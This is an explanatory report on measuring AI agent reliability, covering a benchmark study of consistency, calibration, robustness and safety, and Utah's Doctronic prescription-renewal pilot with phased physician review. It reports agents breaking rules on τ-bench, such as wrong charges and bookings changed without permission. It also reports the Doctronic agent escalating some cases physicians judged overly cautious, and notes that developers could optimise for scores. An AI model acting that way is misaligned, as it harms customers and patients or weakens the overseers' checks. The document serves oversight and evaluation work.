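After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The agent with the highest success rate on GAIA, 79.2%, had an AUROC of 0.57, while one with a success rate of 33.2% had an AUROC of 0.80.

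A high AUROC on τ-bench should also be read with caution. With only 26 tasks, the rise from 0.567 for GPT-5.2 to 0.720 for GPT-5.5 could be due to chance. For most of the 15 models, accepting only the highest-confidence τ-bench runs worked no better than accepting runs at random.

The Brier measure adds little here, because GPT-5.5 could have gotten nearly all of its predictability score on τ-bench by always stating its average success rate, 79.5%. That would have scored $1-0.795\times0.205\approx0.837$, and its actual score was 0.844.

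### Rewording the request and breaking the tools

The researchers tested robustness to wording by having GPT-4o rewrite each instruction five times the way people type, with abbreviations, typos and missing words. A refund request might become "jacket came torn, want money back pls". They also changed data formats, for example from "14:00" to "2:00 PM".

On GAIA, five agents normally succeeded more than 60% of the time. Rewording the questions lowered their success rates to between 77% and 96% of normal. The most accurate agent fell from 79% to about 70%. Rewording mattered less on τ-bench, probably because the airline's tools allow only a few sensible responses to a request. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to run a completely different search.

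Some of these failures may come from the rewording rather than the agents. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to preserve the meaning, but the only checks they describe removed formatting and very short texts. A rewording that lost a detail would have made the task harder or impossible.

Agents seemed to handle technical faults much better. When the test program injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of tool calls, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their normal success rate on GAIA.

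However, the published outline of the program shows that it retries a failed call up to three times before the agent receives an error. The retries succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so the share of calls that return a fault to the agent is only

$$0.2\times0.7\times0.5\times0.3=2.1\%.$$

If the program worked as outlined, the high scores show that agents cope with occasional faults, but not that they can work when one call in five fails.

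### Why safety stays out of the average

GPT-4o, acting as a judge, checked the record of each run for broken rules. On τ-bench, the rules included checking a customer's identity, getting permission before changing a booking and charging the right amount. Recent models broke far fewer rules than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models, which is a concern for a shop that wants an agent to issue refunds.

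The safety score multiplies how often violations occur by how serious they are on average:

$$R_{\text{safety}}=1-P(\text{violation})\times\mathbb{E}[\text{severity}\mid\text{violation}].$$

GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 5 of its 78 runs, or 6.4%, with an average severity of 0.6. Its safety score is therefore $1-0.064\times0.6\approx0.96$.

Rabanser and colleagues leave the safety score out of the reliability average because the average would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still get a safety score of 0.99. Including safety would have raised GPT-5.5's reliability score from 0.89 to 0.90, although the model broke a rule in about one run in 16. The researchers treat safety as a hard constraint that good results elsewhere can't offset.

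The safety score is also an average, so reporting it separately solves only part of the problem. A shop should also read the records of the worst runs and check the severity scale. The judge's instructions class exposure of personal data as "high" severity, but the formula counts most such cases as medium, with half the maximum weight.

### Minimum scores before an agent works alone

How reliable an agent needs to be depends on how its output is used. An inconsistent refund draft wastes a little of an employee's time if the employee has to approve it, but leads to a wrong payment if the agent pays customers directly. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy, and that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts on its own.

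The researchers propose that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety, which an agent must reach before it moves from an isolated pilot to real use, much as aviation systems must pass certification. They don't say what the minimum scores should be, and they warn that developers could optimise for the scores without fixing the underlying faults. They consider passing necessary for deployment but not sufficient.

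A minimum for outcome consistency is useless without a minimum for success. Claude 3 Haiku would pass a consistency threshold of 0.75 even though it failed most of its tasks. The refund shop would do better to set a minimum for each kind of request, such as success in every test run, and let the agent work alone only on the kinds that pass.

Five runs of each kind are too few for this. Even 20 successes in 20 runs show only that the true rate is probably above 86%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates the variation between runs of one task from the variation between tasks, and gives exact formulas for the uncertainty in pass@k and pass^k. More runs of the same 26 tasks would make the results for those tasks more precise but wouldn't show how the agent handles other kinds of requests.

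In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that test results apply only to the exact configuration tested. If the shop changes the model, the instructions or a tool, it has to retest whatever the change could affect. They also count it as a success when an agent detects that it lacks support for a conclusion and hands the case to a person.

### Two objections

Reliability needs to be measured separately because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. Rabanser and colleagues agree that better models would make this unnecessary if they reached 100% accuracy, since an agent that always succeeds is also consistent. But they point out that current models are far from that on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder ones.

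The newer results partly support both sides. Capable recent models repeat their successes much more often than GPT-5.2 did, so reliability can improve along with capability. But GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have almost the same average success and very different records over 20 runs, so a buyer who looked only at the average would miss a difference that matters a lot for unsupervised work.

The other objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. An agent that helps people brainstorm should not produce the same ideas every time, and one that tries different routes to a solution may cope better with obstacles. The researchers reply that users can weight each measure differently or leave it out. For example, the refund shop might not care whether its agent reads the policy or the order record first, as long as it reads both before paying, but it should care whether two customers with the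 same torn jacket get the same answer.

### How much autonomy do companies allow?

Some IT departments already let AI act on its own. TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma* (2026) reports on a May 2026 survey in which Bob Laliberte, an analyst at TheCube Research, asked 330 IT professionals how they use AI to manage networks.

| Use of AI in networking decisions | Share of respondents |
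|---|---|
| Alerts only | 1.2% |
| Recommendations only | 10% |
| Recommendations, with automation that a person triggers | 60% |
| Autonomous actions | 28.5% |

In Laliberte's earlier surveys, the share for autonomous actions was usually about 20%. It is still most common for a person to approve each action, so the company can catch inconsistent results before they take effect. When asked about the biggest barrier to autonomous action, 59.7% of respondents chose trust, or the time needed to validate the technology and become comfortable with it.

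The survey measures what companies allow their agents to do, not whether the agents are reliable enough to do it. Some of the pressure to remove people comes from the growing volume of work. Roy Illsley, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told TechTarget that companies will eventually want to remove people from the process because they slow it down. Jonathan Lebert of the consulting firm Booz Allen favours letting agents plan the work while conventional software with fixed rules checks and carries out each action. He also argues that companies can benefit from agents that support decisions without having full autonomy.

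## Deciding when an agent may work without review: prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has put in writing when physicians may stop checking an AI agent's work. The agent, made by the New York company Doctronic, renews prescriptions for medicines that patients already take. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily suspend state rules to test a product, signed the agreement in October 2025 and announced it in January 2026. In the first phase, a physician has to approve every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy, although Fortune (2026) reported at the time of the announcement that the system worked without a doctor.

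### What the agent asks and when it escalates

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) includes a formulary, or list of permitted drugs, with 192 entries. Most are common medicines such as blood pressure pills, statins, antidepressants and birth control pills. The list excludes controlled substances and injectables. The agent can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new medicine or change a dose.

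The patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The agent reads the drug and dose from the photo and compares them with records from Surescripts, a network that tracks which prescriptions pharmacies have filled. It then asks what the medicine is for, whether it works and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. Finally, it applies clinical guidelines and either recommends renewal or escalates the case to a physician.

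The agent must escalate if Surescripts has a newer prescription with a different dose, if other information conflicts, or if the patient's condition suggests a problem with the medicine. It must also escalate when a case is more complex than "predetermined safety thresholds" allow, but the agreement gives no values for these. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. Doctronic must report how often physicians agree with the agent's decisions, but the agreement doesn't require a numerical confidence score.

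### Three phases

The original agreement planned to reduce review in three phases.

| Phase | Cases | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the prescription goes out |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The state has since made the first step stricter. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now moves to phase 2 separately, after pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move.

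The pilot was still in phase 1 as of the state's latest published updates. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to switch to fully automated renewals soon. But in October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a physician still had to approve every recommendation. As of early December, the state doesn't appear to have announced phase 2 for any group. The agreement's 12-month term ended in late October, and the state doesn't appear to have announced an extension, so it isn't clear whether the pilot is still running.

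Accounts of phase 2 also differ. Under the agreement, physicians review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases.

### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published data from the first five months of its pilot. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The agent escalated the other 28% of cases, and physicians considered 69% of those escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

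| Agent's decision | Physician's view | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 65.5% |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 6.5% |
| Escalate | Agreed | 19.3% |
| Escalate | Overly cautious | 8.7% |

Physicians therefore agreed with the agent in about 85% of all cases. The 6.5% matter most for safety because in phase 2 those prescriptions would go out before a physician could question them. These renewals aren't necessarily errors, since the physician may only have wanted a lab result to confirm the renewal was safe.

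A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, so the second must have approved about two-thirds of the questioned renewals. Neither physician would approve the remaining 3% of the recommendations, or about 2.2% of all cases, on the information available.

The 97% figure is generous because second physicians reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so their reviews could only raise it. They would probably have questioned some of the approved renewals too. The first physicians' questions weren't just random either. If they had been, the second physicians should have approved about 91% of the questioned renewals instead of two-thirds.

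In its *Healthcare AI* slides, the State of Utah told the licensing board that clinicians agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with each other. This is a reasonable standard for routine decisions, but it doesn't measure how serious the disagreements are. Two physicians disagreeing about whether to wait for a blood test would count the same as an agent missing a dangerous drug interaction.

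Doctronic rated its disagreements by risk, from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident by then. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office concluded that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

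The five-month sample was small. If it had contained 250 cases, including 180 recommendations to renew, the 95% confidence interval for the 91% agreement rate would be about 86% to 94%.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals. If the agent approved every case that physicians thought it had been overly cautious to escalate, the share of cases it handles would rise from 72% to 81%. But the agent evidently can't reliably separate these cases from the 19.3% that it was right to escalate, so a looser rule would probably approve some of those too. The state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said there was no hurry to reduce it.

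The office also says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less, but the pilot's prices seem to conflict with this. Medical Economics (2026) reported that patients paid $4 per renewal and could get a free video visit with a physician if the agent turned them down. Each visit presumably costs Doctronic more than $4.

### What 250 reviews can show

Suppose physicians review 250 recommended renewals in one medication group and find no serious error, such as renewing a blood thinner for a patient with internal bleeding. As with the 299 failure-free runs needed to show 99% reliability, the 95% upper limit is the error rate $p$ at which 250 independent cases would still have a 5% chance of containing no error:

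$$p=1-0.05^{1/250}\approx1.2\%.$$

The true rate may be far lower, but 250 clean reviews can't rule out a rate just below 1.2%. The next table applies the same formula to other numbers of reviews.

| Reviews without a serious error | 95% upper limit | Serious errors in 10,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 10.1% | 1,015 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 119 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 1 |

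The first row shows why the state's change to the rule matters. If the "medication groups" are the formulary's nine drug classes, 250 reviews in total would have given each group only 28 on average. Requiring 250 in each group raises the total to at least 2,250 and lowers the limit for an average group from about 10% to 1.2%.

Drugs within a class can carry very different risks. The class for preventing blood clots contains aspirin as well as the stronger blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. If 230 of the 250 reviews concerned aspirin, they would provide little evidence about the other drugs. The cardiovascular class has about 40 drugs, so 250 reviews would average about six per drug.

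The new rule counts prescriptions that pharmacies have filled, so it leaves out renewals that a physician blocks in phase 1. An error rate has to include those renewals, because they are the ones that would have gone wrong without review. At the 91% agreement rate, 250 immediate approvals would come from about 275 recommendations, and the physician would have questioned the other 25.

Rare errors will probably go unseen in phase 1. If one in 1,000 renewals has a serious error, there is a 78% chance that 250 reviews will contain none. Phase 2 adds more evidence, and physicians can still call a patient if they spot a mistake soon after the prescription goes out. Problems would take much longer to detect in phase 3. If a group had 1,000 renewals a month and one in 500 was seriously wrong, a 10% sample would have an 18% chance of including at least one error each month. Finding the first error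 would take five or six months on average.

### How much agreement is enough?

The Doctronic agreement lists the physician agreement rate as a benchmark for phase 1 but doesn't set a minimum, although Utah's other pilots have one. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that Legion Health must exceed 98% agreement over its first 250 requests and reach 99% over the next 1,000. For pilots in which AI starts a new treatment, such as Nolla Health's acne prescriptions, the office requires at least 95% agreement and no case in which the system continued past a mandatory stop.

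Doctronic's five-month rate of 91% would fail both tests, although the company may have improved since then. The more favorable figure of 97% would still be below Legion's threshold.

Testing only 250 cases also leaves uncertainty about whether a system meets the 98% threshold. Legion can have at most four disagreements to pass, but a system with a true agreement rate of 97% would pass about 13% of the time.

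It makes sense for the review requirement to depend on how much harm an error could do, just as a firm chooses a cutoff based on costs. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that physicians check Nolla's prescriptions in advance for only the first 100 patients. The pilot covers eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. If physicians find no errors in those 100 cases, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3%, which may be acceptable when the likely harm is dry skin but not when it is internal bleeding.

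### Why agreement is weaker evidence than outcomes

Physicians who reviewed renewals in the Doctronic pilot used the information the agent had gathered to judge whether each renewal was appropriate. If the agent didn't ask about a symptom, or the patient didn't know about a problem, the physician might not know about it either.

Suppose a patient takes metformin, a diabetes drug that the kidneys remove from the body, and her kidney function has declined since her last visit. She feels well and reports no side effects. The agent recommends renewal, the physician reads its summary and agrees, and the case counts as a success. A recent blood test would have shown that the dose needed checking.

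Such shared blind spots weaken the result of the 250 reviews. If reviewers can detect only a share $d$ of the serious errors, finding none gives an upper limit of roughly

$$\frac{1.2\%}{d}.$$

The limit is 2.4% if they can detect half of them and 6% if they can detect one in five. More reviews of the same kind would lower these limits but wouldn't measure $d$.

The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review. A physician who sees the agent's recommendation first may be inclined to accept it. An independent reviewer who interviewed the patient and read the full medical record before seeing the recommendation would provide much better evidence.

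The company's evidence from before the pilot has the same weakness of measuring agreement. In its study of 500 urgent-care consultations, the agent's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The study also tested a different task from renewing prescriptions.

Checking outcomes would mean following patients after renewal to see whether they had side effects, went to hospital or stopped taking the medicine. This could reveal errors that both the agent and the physician missed, as well as benefits. For example, a patient who runs out of blood pressure pills because no appointment is available may be worse off than one who gets an imperfect renewal. The office said on its status page that it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

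Outcomes are harder to study than agreement. People who choose an AI service may be healthier or more comfortable with technology than other patients, so comparing the two groups could mislead. Randomly assigning eligible volunteers to the agent or to the usual process would solve this, but the trial would need about 4,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious events from 0.5% to 1%. A reasonable compromise would be to use physicians' reviews to catch obvious faults early and keep collecting outcomes for much longer.

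### The case for easier renewals

The state and the company argue that waiting for a renewal can also harm patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites estimates that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and that not taking medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. The office hopes the agent will cut waiting times from weeks to minutes and help people in rural areas.

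The pilot can address only a small part of that national figure, because an easier renewal doesn't help people who can't afford their medicine or decide not to take it. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulties in getting a prescription, a category that includes being unable to afford the medicine.

The memorandum also compares the agent with current practice. Physicians often approve renewals from a queue without a detailed review, and Utah already lets pharmacists give emergency refills from their own records. Requiring Doctronic to obtain full medical records would therefore hold it to a higher standard than some existing services. But the office concedes that pharmacists can talk to patients face to face, and that up-to-date records matter most for long-term conditions, which the pilot covers. A writer in Drug Topics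 (2026) points out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient who takes lisinopril, but the agent can't.

The office recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their records or see a physician by video. It argued that the formulary already excludes the drugs for which records matter most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. This argument is weaker than it sounds because the formulary includes metformin and statins, and the same memorandum lists kidney tests as relevant to metformin and liver tests as relevant to statins.

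### The request to suspend the pilot

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent the state a letter on 20 April asking it to suspend the pilot immediately. The eleven members who signed it wrote that every renewal requires a clinical decision about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the medicine still works, and that patients who keep renewing without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also objected that the state hadn't consulted them before the launch.

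The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office said the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every renewal. They added that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, that the state could cancel the pilot at any time, and that the board was welcome to examine the agreement and escalation rates.

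This was a good answer for phase 1, but the board was mainly worried about phase 2, when renewals without a physician's assessment would begin. The state later responded to that worry more directly by setting up a working group with the board, introducing the separate count for each medication group, and removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a headache medicine, from the formulary. The memorandum also proposed that patients on certain blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before each renewal and see a physician after about 90 days.

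John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, said in January that AI without physician input poses serious risks to patients and physicians (Axios, *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026). By November, HealthDay had quoted him as saying that AI practising on its own should meet the same very high standards as people, and that he didn't think it could. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board in June to push for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

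### Scope creep and licensing

Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, warned in *JAMA Health Forum* of "scope creep", TechTarget reports. Once an organisation has accepted an AI system, the vendor may be able to change it substantially without the same scrutiny. She also found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if an error injures a patient.

The office has since answered part of the criticism about liability. It proposed removing a clause in Doctronic's terms of service that said the company couldn't be liable for malpractice. It now says that companies in its pilots must have insurance or cover such claims themselves, and that patients keep their usual legal remedies.

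The warning about later changes is harder to answer. Doctronic hopes to add injectables, including GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and weight loss, but it needs the office's written approval to change the formulary. Under the agreement, Doctronic is also expected to update its clinical guidelines and train the system on patient outcomes, and the count of 250 doesn't have to restart after such a change. If the company replaced the underlying model after 240 reviews, the new system could complete the count with only ten physician reviews.

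In one of Utah's newer pilots, Nolla's system can start a treatment, which Doctronic's can't, but it has its own agreement and review period. HealthDay reports that Nolla met the licensing board before approval and that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed in *Health Affairs* that AI systems doing clinicians' work should need a licence based on common standards. Utah's pilots support his case because the required agreement rate currently depends on each company's contract. A common standard could still set lower requirements for acne creams than for blood thinners.

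Utah lists licensing as one of four long-term options, alongside supervision by physicians, clinical trials and monitoring throughout a system's life. Under its licensing model, the US Food and Drug Administration would evaluate an AI system's training. The system would then complete a "digital residency" monitored by the state, similar to the supervised years that new doctors spend in hospitals. The licensing division would continue to enforce the rules afterwards.

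Unlike a doctor's licence, a licence for software would have to specify which updates require a return to supervised practice. A doctor's knowledge changes gradually, but a company can replace a model overnight and introduce the same new mistake for every patient at once.
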